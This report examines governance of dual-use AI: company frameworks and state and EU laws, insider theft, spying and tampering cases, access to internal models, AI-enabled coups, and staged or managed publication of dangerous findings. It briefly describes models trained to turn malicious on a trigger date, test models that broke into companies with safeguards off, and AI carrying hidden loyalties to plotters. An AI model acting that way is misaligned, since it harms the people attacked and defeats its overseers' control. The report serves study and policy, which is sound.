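The largest AI developers mostly rely on safety frameworks that they write themselves. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic test new models for dangerous capabilities and promise stronger safeguards for any model that crosses a set threshold. Unlike the biology rules, these frameworks cover the model itself. But each company sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

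Smaller developers do less than large ones to address dual-use risks. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), draws on workshops, public discussions and private meetings held between 2022 and 2025, including six closed roundtables with companies. Small and medium-sized firms commonly told the researchers that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority and that they felt much less able than big companies to deal with them. The researchers also found that large companies' efforts were inconsistent and that some were more open than others about their methods.

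The SIPRI finding comes from conversations, not a survey, so it can't show what share of small firms neglect the issue. Firms that accept an invitation to discuss peace and security are probably more interested in the subject than average, so neglect could be more common than these conversations suggest. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that self-governance won't be enough and that governments should set minimum standards so that careful firms aren't at a disadvantage.

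California's SB 53, which also protects whistleblowers, turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. It applies to developers of foundation models (general models that people can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of the duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased models from theft. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

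SB 53 lets the state punish a company for breaking its own framework, but it lets the company decide how demanding the framework is. A company can change a commitment if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Developers must normally report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. But the theft of a model's parameters counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so a company that discovered an employee had copied its best model might have no duty under this provision to tell the state.

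The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further in what it requires within companies. The code is voluntary, but signing it is a convenient way to show compliance with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Signatories that develop these models must assess risks that include chemical and biological weapons, normally with help from outside evaluators, and send the EU's AI Office a report before release. They must also assign responsibility for managing these risks within the company and protect against insiders, for example through background checks on people who could obtain an unreleased model's parameters. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act by other means.

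| | Who decides whether to go ahead | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US policy on high-risk biology | The funding agency, after advice from the independent body | The institution's panel, the agency and the independent body, before funding |
| Developers' own frameworks | Company executives | Company staff and any outside testers they invite |
| SB 53 | Company executives, within their published framework | California's attorney general, usually after a breach |
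| EU code | Company executives, though the AI Office can have a model withdrawn | Outside evaluators in most cases, and the AI Office |

Only the biology policy lets someone outside the organisation refuse a project before it begins, because the government funds the work. An AI company that funds its own research needs no such approval, and most outside scrutiny comes around the time of release, after the company has paid for and built the model. The biology policy also makes a named scientist responsible for each project. SB 53 and the EU code place their duties on the company, so an AI researcher who sees a dangerous use for a new method has no comparable duty to declare it in writing.

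None of these rules covers the protein-design model from the example. It involves no biological agent until someone builds a design. It isn't a general-purpose model, so neither SB 53 nor the EU code covers it, and the AI Act exempts models built solely for scientific research. It is also probably too small to reach California's threshold. ESM3, a large protein model released by EvolutionaryScale in 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a hundredth of that threshold.

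In October 2023, US President Joe Biden ordered developers to report to the government on models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training used more than 10²³ operations. ESM3 exceeded that threshold about tenfold. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

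## What have insiders done with their access?

Where no outside rule covers a model, its safety depends on the people with access to its files. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) argues that insiders are better placed than outsiders to do harm because they already have access, know how the organisation protects itself and may have authority over others.

Insiders at AI companies have copied confidential files and tampered with models, and prosecutors say one secretly recorded meetings. No public case involves an insider using a company's model to attack people, although many safety researchers worry about this.

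| Insider | Access that came with the job | Act | How it came to light | Legal position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linwei Ding, Google software engineer | Confidential files on AI data centres | Copied more than 2,000 pages to a personal account, 2022–23 | Google learned that he had presented himself as head of a Chinese start-up | Jury convicted him in January 2026; seven theft convictions stand, but a judge overturned those for espionage; he is appealing |
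| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI engineer | Offices and internal AI tools, but not the room in question | Allegedly hid a recorder in an executive conference room, 2026 | Security staff swept the room | Charged in October 2026 with intercepting conversations; pleaded not guilty |
| Xuechen Li, xAI engineer | Confidential material about Grok | Allegedly copied it before leaving to join OpenAI, 2025 | xAI says it checked its security logs | Judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in June 2026 |
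| ByteDance intern | Shared computers for training models | Allegedly disrupted a research team's training runs, 2024 | Colleagues reportedly investigated runs that kept failing | ByteDance dismissed him and sued him |
| Unnamed staff at xAI | Grok's standing instructions | Changed them without approval, February and May 2025 | Users noticed | No public charges |

Only Ding's case has produced a criminal conviction. Most public information about the ByteDance and Grok cases comes from the companies, which chose what to disclose.

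### Theft

Google hired Ding in 2019 and gave him access to files on the chips and software that train its large models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded thousands of pages to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began setting up another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

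Ding tried to hide this. Prosecutors said in the 2024 indictment that he pasted text from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs, which helped him get past Google's checks. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that they also alleged an intern used his identity card to make him seem to be in the office while he was promoting Zhisuan in China. In December 2023 Google questioned him about an upload he had made from China, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the material. Google found the earlier uploads only after learning, at the end of that month, that he had spoken at an investors' event in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive, so it might never have caught a thief who didn't need to raise money in public.

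In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out part of the jury's verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding, while copying the files, knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government. Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, but he applied in late 2023, months after the main period of copying. Ding is appealing against his remaining convictions (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

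Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for the seriousness of the theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine (Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*). Someone who expects to build a valuable company on stolen designs might accept that penalty, though a conviction also makes it hard to find work in the industry again. In October, the US government went on to sanction five Chinese entities connected with Ding (Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

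The material Ding took would help a competitor train models faster, but nobody could use it directly to hurt people. Theft of a model's trained parameters would be more dangerous, and no public case involves an employee of a leading developer stealing them. The closest case was in January 2024, when someone at a customer of the French AI company Mistral leaked a version of an older model that Mistral had shared with the customer early.

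The evidence against Li is thinner. xAI sued him in August 2025 and sued OpenAI a month later. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI for good on 15 June 2026. She ruled that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him (The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026)). Her ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and left open whether Li copied the files. Californian courts won't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so companies there depend on catching the copying itself. Once an engineer has moved, it is very hard to separate stolen secrets from ordinary expertise.

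### Spying

Since Chhabria's ruling on Ding, no employee of a leading AI developer stands convicted of spying, meaning gathering an organisation's secrets for a foreign government.

The allegations against Alfozan come closest. He joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025. Prosecutors say he wasn't authorised to enter the conference room where staff found the recorder, which someone had plugged into the back of a television and covered with toilet paper. Security staff later found a similar device in a bag he had left in another company building, according to *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device had booked one-way ticket* (Hindustan Times). In November prosecutors described hundreds of audio files on his computer, some with AI-generated transcripts, and a photograph of a confidential term sheet for a partnership with another company (*Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured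 secrets on hidden bug, US says*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Prosecutors also say he was in contact with Saudi officials, including the communications minister. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian article based on Financial Times reporting, adds that he repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI work tool, about the company's meetings with that ministry and with Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company.

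None of this proves that he was working for Saudi Arabia. He is charged with using a device to intercept conversations (US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026)). In October, prosecutors acknowledged that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. His lawyers call him an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. OpenAI said in October that it had no sign that he had taken model parameters, source code or customer data.

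Foreign governments have used technology workers as spies. In 2022 a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, who had worked at Twitter, of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to identify their critics. Prosecutors accused another former Twitter employee, Ali Alzabarah, of similar conduct, but he left the country before they could charge him.

### Sabotage and tampering

Sabotage of AI research is hard to recognise because training runs often fail for innocent reasons. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research team's model. Anonymous posts had claimed that he was angry about how the company allocated computing time, and that his colleagues spent weeks looking for faults in their own work. Some posts put the damage at tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance said that figure was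 greatly exaggerated and that its commercial models were unaffected. It then sued him for 8 million yuan, a little over $1 million. He reportedly denied responsibility.

That December, a paper with the intern as its lead author won a best paper award at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. A recruiter looking only at his technical record would have had no reason to turn him away, whatever he did to his colleagues' experiments.

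The changes to Grok were simpler and involved editing its system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. In February 2025 users discovered that the prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had made the change without asking. On 14 May Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim that Musk had helped to spread. xAI said someone had bypassed its review of code changes early that morning. It promised to publish the prompts and to stop staff from changing them without review.

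Outsiders can't check xAI's claim that the edit to Grok was unauthorised, because the company never named anyone. Users would have seen the same thing if a manager had asked for the edit.

Both changes to Grok were easy to notice and reverse. Someone with access to a model's training could make a more lasting change. Martin and Mercer cite experiments in which researchers trained language models to start behaving maliciously on a certain date, and later training didn't fully remove the behaviour. Nobody has publicly reported finding hidden behaviour of this kind, planted by an insider, in a released model.

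### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

The drug-design experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is the closest AI has come to insiders using a model for harm, and the company approved it. There has been a real attack in biology, though people still dispute who carried it out. In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually blamed Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had spent years developing anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence institute in Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

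The scientific case against Ivins rested on a flask of spores that he kept. The spores in the letters contained several rare genetic variants, which the FBI's laboratories also found in samples from that flask. A National Research Council committee concluded in 2011 that the match was consistent with the flask being the source, but that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the spores came from. Congress's audit office later criticised how the FBI had validated its genetic tests. Some colleagues doubted that Ivins could have dried so many spores without anyone noticing. The remaining evidence was circumstantial, and included the unusually long hours Ivins spent alone in the laboratory at night shortly before the letters went out.

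If the FBI was right, the institute's protective mission didn't restrain him. He had the spores for testing vaccines. Prosecutors believed he wanted to revive support for a struggling vaccine programme. If so, his attachment to the mission was part of his motive. His standing as an expert also protected him, since the FBI used him as a technical adviser early in the investigation. The Army had missed warning signs too. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts who reviewed his medical records concluded that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance, and that officials could have obtained the records before 2001.

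If the FBI was wrong, the case shows how suspicion of insiders can ruin innocent people. Investigators had spent years pursuing Steven Hatfill, another former scientist at the institute, before clearing him, and the government paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. Either way, knowing the institute's purpose helps very little in predicting what any one member of staff would do.

### Five cases and no denominator

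These cases don't show how common misuse by insiders is, because nobody has published how many people at AI companies can copy confidential files, change a model's instructions or obtain its parameters. Five known cases among 50 people with such access would be far more worrying than five among 50,000.

The numerator is also unreliable, because it leaves out every act that nobody noticed. Martin and Mercer point out that organisations tend to treat the absence of detected acts as evidence that nothing happened. The known AI insiders left unusually visible clues, such as a speech to investors, a recorder behind a television or a chatbot that talked about South Africa when asked about something else. Harmful use of an internal model might leave only a log that the company alone can read. The lack of known cases is therefore weaker evidence against harmful use than it would be against acts that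 outsiders could see.

### Models that only staff can use

Companies use new models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before its launch, and Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). Before release, only staff and invited testers can use the most capable model available.

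Some staff can also use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safeguards that make public models refuse dangerous requests. Researchers need them because they can't measure how much a model could help a poisoner if it refuses to answer. Anthropic, for example, used a version of Mythos Preview without these safeguards in a virology trial. But these safety tests require the company to create the version a malicious employee would most want.

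Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* suggests that a malicious employee could get a well-behaved model to hand its parameters to a foreign government, or remove a model's safety filters and use it to run a large cyberattack. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, reports that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's models were also running without their usual safety monitoring when they broke into three companies during tests. These were accidents with no malicious employee involved, but they show that developers have run capable models with some protections off.

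Delaney and colleagues suggest judging the danger by whether the insider has the means, motive and opportunity to do harm. They measure means against what anyone can already get, so an employee gains very little by asking an unreleased model for something a free open-weight model would also provide. An insider's advantage is greatest when a company keeps a model from the public because it is dangerous. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected cybersecurity partners because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws. That decision protected the public from outsiders, but it also made Anthropic employees' access more valuable.

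In its February 2026 risk report, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic said its current security standard did not cover sophisticated insiders because stopping them would require more investment than it had made. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney say the industry's defences are probably insufficient against governments that want to steal or misuse internal models, and they want US intelligence agencies to help.

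Existing law requires little of developers on internal use. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months, but they file these reports privately and the law sets no minimum standard for the contents. Transformer found that the state has one AI science adviser to review them. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, uses nearly identical wording. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but the auditors will check only whether companies follow their own plans.

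### Checking people before and after trusting them

Martin and Mercer divide personnel security, the usual defence against insider threats, into stages. Before trusting someone, an organisation can check their identity, criminal record and employment history, and perhaps look for serious debts or links to hostile groups. After granting access, it can watch for unusual behaviour and give colleagues a confidential way to raise concerns. Both stages depend on the organisation's governance and culture, which Martin and Mercer call foundations.

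Checks on applicants are of limited use because most known insiders turned against their organisation after they joined. Ding had been at Google for about three years before he started copying files. Psychological screening helps only a little, because traits such as narcissism are associated with only a slightly higher risk. Screening by nationality would put thousands of honest employees under suspicion and still miss anyone who sells secrets for money. Companies may be tempted to do it anyway, especially now that prosecutors have brought their two best-known cases against people born in China and Saudi Arabia. Alfozan's lawyer, William Pernik, said that "where someone was born is not evidence of anything". In 2022 the US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme of prosecutions aimed at Chinese espionage, after several cases against academics had collapsed.

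Supervision catches some of what the early checks miss, but it can be slow. OpenAI's sweep found the recorder, but only after weeks of recording, if prosecutors' dates are right. More monitoring also has drawbacks. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep an open research culture, partly because it attracts staff and encourages new ideas. A company could also use the logs that help it catch thieves to identify an employee collecting evidence for a regulator, which may discourage the whistleblowers whom the laws in California and Europe are supposed to protect.

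The most dependable measure is to limit what any one person can access. Delaney and colleagues distinguish people who can only query an internal model, people who can train it further and people who can obtain its parameters. They recommend that developers tell regulators how many employees and contractors are in each group, and how many can use versions with reduced safeguards. These figures would supply part of the denominator needed to calculate a rate of insider misuse, but Delaney and colleagues want them kept confidential to avoid helping malicious insiders. They also suggest requiring more than one person to approve sensitive operations.

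Such limits weaken over time because employees tend to keep old permissions when they change roles. Martin and Mercer warn that a determined insider can usually find a way around access controls. AI tools make the problem worse. The size and complexity of OpenAI's main code repository may once have deterred some would-be thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. If prosecutors are right about Alfozan's questions to Codex, he used the company's own AI to find out which meetings mattered. A company that gives all its staff such a tool therefore needs to make sure the tool shows each person only what they could already open.

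The rule also has to be built into the system. xAI already had a review process when someone changed Grok's instructions in May 2025, but that person bypassed it. Controls on insiders are stricter in biology. Since the anthrax letters, the US government has required people who work with the most dangerous pathogens to pass a suitability assessment before they get access, and their institutions must keep assessing them afterwards. No equivalent US law covers people who can use an unrestricted AI model.

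It is uncertain how well any of this works. Martin and Mercer, who come from security and AI research respectively, call personnel security immature and say many of its established practices have little empirical support.

### When the insider is in charge

All these measures depend on someone more senior watching. A chief executive can approve their own access, choose the head of security and decide which logs anyone reads. Leaders who openly relax a rule have authorised the new use, as Google's leaders did when they dropped the company's pledge on weapons. But leaders who secretly use a model for a purpose their organisation forbids are misusing their access like any other insider, and fewer people can stop them.

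Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the most extreme version of this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research group Forethought. Nobody has ever seized a country alone. Plotters need soldiers, police and officials to obey them, and coups fail when enough of these people refuse. They argue that if AI systems could do the work of these people, a small group that controlled the systems would need far less cooperation. The group might be a head of state, military commanders or the leaders of an AI company.

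*AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. Leaders could replace staff or soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to them and not to the law. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into systems that the government or armed forces then adopt. Or a few people could have sole access to AI with unmatched capabilities, such as planning or cyberattack. To prevent this, the paper proposes that developers forbid their models to help with coups, have experts look for hidden loyalties, and stop any small group from having exclusive use of the most powerful systems.

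In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) also worry that if AI greatly speeds up a company's own research, its leaders could accumulate power without anyone outside noticing. They recommend tiered access to internal models and two oversight bodies inside each company. The obvious weakness is that they address these proposals to the companies, whose leaders would presumably appoint the people meant to watch them.

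An AI company would probably struggle to seize a country with software alone, because it has no army and a government can arrest its chief executive or cut off its data centres' electricity. This objection to the coup argument is weaker if the armed forces have already adopted autonomous weapons, or if the plotter is the head of state.

Another objection is that several companies and countries are developing similar systems, so rivals could expose or resist a plot. Their ability to do so depends on how far ahead the leading group is, and outsiders can't measure a lead that exists only inside a company. A conspiracy would also need engineers, any of whom might talk. Davidson and his co-authors expect it to need fewer of them as AI takes over more of the work. Anthropic says that Claude already writes over 80% of the company's code, although people still direct that work and could refuse to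 continue.

The scenario requires AI far more capable than any in the public record, and no one has attempted it, so any estimate of its probability is a guess. The narrower claim that staff will lose leverage as companies need fewer of them is much easier to accept. OpenAI's staff could force their board to reverse its decision in 2023 because the company couldn't function without them. Losing that leverage would weaken a check on ordinary misconduct by executives, even if nobody ever planned a coup.

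However, the remedies conflict with ordinary personnel security, which protects a dangerous model from theft by giving as few people as possible access to it. Preventing the company's leaders from monopolising the model means giving outsiders access to it, or at least letting them see how the company uses it, and each additional person with access could steal it. Letting outside auditors read the usage logs without being able to run the model would reduce the conflict, provided that the company's leaders can't edit the logs first.

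## Can researchers control a finding after they publish it?

An employer can take away a model from an employee who misuses it, but researchers have no such power over their readers. A paper may say the research was meant to cure a disease or strengthen a defence, but readers can use the result for any purpose. The law does little to change this. Copyright protects a paper's wording, not the method it describes. A patent owner can sue people who use the invention without permission, but has to publish the details to get the patent. A licence on data or software doesn't stop people who ignore it.

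Researchers therefore have the most control before publication. They can publish everything, or redact the details that would help someone repeat the work, as the drug-design team did. They can delay publication until someone fixes the fault they found. They can share the sensitive parts only with people who accept conditions, or decide not to do the work. Redaction makes a result harder to check, and a skilled reader may fill the gaps anyway. A delay helps only while nobody else makes the same discovery, and conditions work only if someone enforces them. Abandoning the work gives up its benefits and doesn't stop another laboratory from doing it.

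### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch and pass on flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. The groups wanted to find out whether it could gain the ability to spread that way, and which mutations health agencies should watch for.

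Fouchier sent his paper to Science and Kawaoka sent his to Nature. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, asked the journals to publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board couldn't force them to comply. In January flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, but it lasted a year.

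Redaction made sense only if the scientists and health officials who needed the details could still get them. US officials tried to arrange this but ran into export controls and freedom of information law. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting, mostly flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The board looked at revised versions in March. Fouchier's now made it clearer that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died. The board approved Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, and the journals published them in May and June. Michael Osterholm, who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that the government had arranged the March meeting to produce that result.

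The board could reasonably change its mind because the papers had been revised. But redaction had also lost much of its value by then, because Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011 and other scientists had seen drafts. No one has reported any harmful use of either paper, but that is only mildly reassuring, since few people have the skills and facilities to repeat the experiments. The benefit is also hard to measure. Health agencies look for such mutations when they assess new strains, but nobody can point to a pandemic that the papers prevented.

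### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs from a short prompt. It released a version about a twelfth of the full size and held back the larger versions, along with the training data and code. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

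OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers working with it had found that people rated the full model's text as only slightly more credible than text from the version released in August. OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but it didn't consider this accurate enough to use alone. These results supported the final release, but they couldn't show whether the delay had prevented any misuse, which is hard to detect because spammers have no reason to disclose which model they used.

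OpenAI controlled its own model for nine months but lost control of the capability after six, when two recent graduates of Brown University released a model of about the same size in August. They had trained it with roughly $50,000 worth of donated computing. Critics also accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention and of keeping academics from studying its model. The company's fears look premature but not foolish, since criminals later used better models for fraud.

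OpenAI offered GPT-3 in 2020 as an online service, which let it monitor customers and cut off their access. When it launched GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld even the model's size and training methods, citing both safety and competition. Outsiders could not tell how much each reason mattered. Other developers, including Meta, kept releasing models for anyone to download, and OpenAI did so again in 2025. Developers that still stage their releases now tend to start with selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, instead of starting with smaller models.

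### AI-designed toxins and DNA orders

A study of how well suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA is the most developed attempt so far to publish a dangerous AI finding without releasing the details that make it dangerous. Screening software checks orders for resemblance to known threats. Protein-design software weakens this check because it can change much of a protein's sequence in ways meant to preserve its shape, which largely determines its function.

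In October 2023 Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist, and Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, used freely available tools to design variants of the plant toxin ricin on a computer. They asked two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to run thousands of the variants through their screening systems, which missed them. Wittmann told a Microsoft Research podcast that the main screening systems had a fix within a week or two.

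The team then followed the practice of computer security researchers, who keep a new flaw secret until someone has repaired it. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the team reasoned that they might as well tell anyone who had the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment in a few hours. Jacob Beal, who works on screening software, saw no reason to make the discovery easy for anyone further from it.

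A fix for ricin might not work for other proteins, so the team widened the test to 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins. They generated about 76,000 designs, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The researchers predicted each variant's structure and scored it on how closely it resembled the original and how reliable the prediction was. Variants that scored well on both were the most likely to work, so it was most important for the software to catch them.

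The original software tools flagged nearly all the natural proteins, but their results on the variants differed greatly, and some caught hardly any of the most likely ones. After the repairs, the tools caught an average of 97% of these, as Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. In July 2024 the team gave the details to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members include more than 40 companies and organisations. The paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025).

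The researchers worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the variants would be toxic. The study is good evidence of a gap in the software but weaker evidence that anyone could have exploited it. James Diggans of Twist told reporters that "close to zero" people had tried to make malicious proteins.

In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether a customer could defeat the repaired software by ordering a gene in short pieces. Two of the four tools handled the pieces well without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two did better than before. They also cite laboratory work on harmless proteins suggesting that current design tools struggle to make a protein that still works and gets past the repaired software. They expect this protection to weaken as design tools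 improve, and want software that can predict what a sequence does. Screening also misses people who don't place an order, and CEP's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) points out that a laboratory with its own equipment could make a protein without going through a gatekeeper.

### Who may see the sensitive data

The team took far longer to decide what to publish than to find or repair the flaw. Wittmann said the decision took between a year and a half and nearly two years. Some of the experts the team consulted wanted full disclosure so that people could build defences, but others thought such information should never circulate. When the team submitted the paper to Science, the peer reviewers asked for some of the details it had withheld.

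The solution was to hand the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva. Anyone can read the paper. The team sorted the restricted material into three tiers, according to how much work it would save someone who wanted to do harm:

1. The rewritten protein sequences.
2. The same sequences with a record of which ones the software flagged.
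3. The code that produced them.

Researchers who want the restricted material give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved users sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* also describes provisions for declassifying the material if the risk falls and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme.

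The form asks applicants to declare their purpose, which a published paper can't require of its readers. The committee still has to judge whether the declaration is true. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS told Microsoft Research that the team wanted most people to be able to get access if they had a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. The committee gives rejected applicants its reasons, which they can contest. This is fairer than refusing without explanation, although a dishonest applicant could learn from the reasons.

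Managed access led the team to publish more in this case. Alexanian said the team restored a lot of information between the December 2024 preprint and the final paper. If the US government had been able to set up a similar scheme in 2012, the biosecurity board might have had less reason to choose between publishing the bird flu methods and withholding them. Wittmann and Wheeler's team has also put the sensitive data from its 2026 study under IBBIS's control.

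### Could AI researchers copy the arrangement?

The screening study suited managed access because the team could separate its finding from the material that would save an attacker effort. Many AI methods can't be split this way. The drug-design team mainly reversed a penalty for toxicity, so describing that change reveals the method. A new way to get round a model's refusals may fit into one paragraph, and any useful description of it would give an attacker the method.

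Sensitive training data is easier to separate from the rest. *Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI* (2026) proposes that governments and research funders restrict a narrow set of data on pathogens and keep almost everything else open. There is early evidence that data on viruses that infect humans improves a model's predictions about them, so such data might be worth protecting. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that redacting what is already public is unlikely to work. She would instead control the very large datasets that laboratories have yet to produce.

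The Nuclear Threat Initiative also recommends managed access for the tools themselves. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), which draws on interviews with more than 20 experts, recommends tighter access for riskier tools, balanced against fair access for legitimate users. This works well when a tool runs on the developer's servers, but giving users a copy is much riskier. Meta gave the parameters of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted them online. An agreement not to share a model may help to identify and punish whoever leaks it, but can't undo the leak.

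AI research also comes out too quickly for a small committee to handle. NeurIPS received more than 20,000 submissions in 2025. If just one in a thousand needed a decision like the one on DNA screening, a gatekeeper would face 20 cases a year from that conference alone. A delay of 18 months can make an AI result obsolete, and Alexanian's own advice was "Let's do it faster next time". Government AI security institutes have some of the necessary expertise, but researchers in other countries may not trust a foreign government to decide who sees their work.

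### What conferences ask of authors

AI researchers publish mostly at conferences, so conference organisers are the nearest equivalent to the editors at Science. In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring each paper to include a statement of the work's wider effects, including possible harms. The organisers also sent 13 technically strong papers that had raised ethical concerns to specialist reviewers, then rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition of changes, which in some cases meant removing a dataset.

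That is direct evidence that ethics review can change what a conference publishes, but it concerns 11 papers out of more than 9,000 submissions. Ethics reviewers also look at privacy, consent and bias, so some of the 11 may have had nothing to do with misuse. Rejection also doesn't remove a paper from circulation, because authors often post their work online before a conference judges it.

The written statements seem to have done less. Researchers who read samples of them found that many were vague and focused on benefits. In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that included a question about harms. The International Conference on Machine Learning has required an impact statement since 2024, but it supplies a standard sentence for authors who think that nothing needs highlighting. Authors can comply by pasting in that sentence without considering misuse.

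Earlier review may have more effect than a conference's review of the finished paper, because the work can still change. In 2020, a Stanford University institute began withholding AI grants until applicants had described the possible harms and discussed them with a panel. In a survey after the first year, 58% of the applicants who responded said that the process had influenced the design of their project. The survey was small, and the applicants were reporting their own behaviour to colleagues at the same university.

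### Openness and the chance of repair

People have also misused safety research, reusing published work on protecting models to weaken their safeguards. The usual argument for publishing anyway is that defenders can't repair a fault they don't know about. In 2019, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI found support for this argument when they built Grover, a fake news generator. Grover could recognise its own articles with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detectors, so the researchers argued for releasing such generators. However, their result covers text from one known model, and an attacker can use a different one.

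The DNA study supports a narrower version of the argument. Only the suppliers and the firms that write their software could repair the flaw, and they did so after a private warning. Publishing first would also have alerted attackers, without achieving anything the warning didn't. Openness was more useful after the repairs, because other researchers could look for faults the team had missed. Diggans wanted someone to repeat the study every six months, because the design tools it had used were already two years old.

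A company that is warned privately about a fault may not fix it, so computer security researchers often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish regardless. This makes sense when the company can send a repair to everyone who uses its product. An AI developer can do this for a model on its own servers, but not for one that people have already downloaded. Publishing a new attack on a downloaded model therefore warns its users but also leaves every existing copy exposed. The problem is harder still with bird flu, because the repair would be a vaccine or better surveillance, which could take years.

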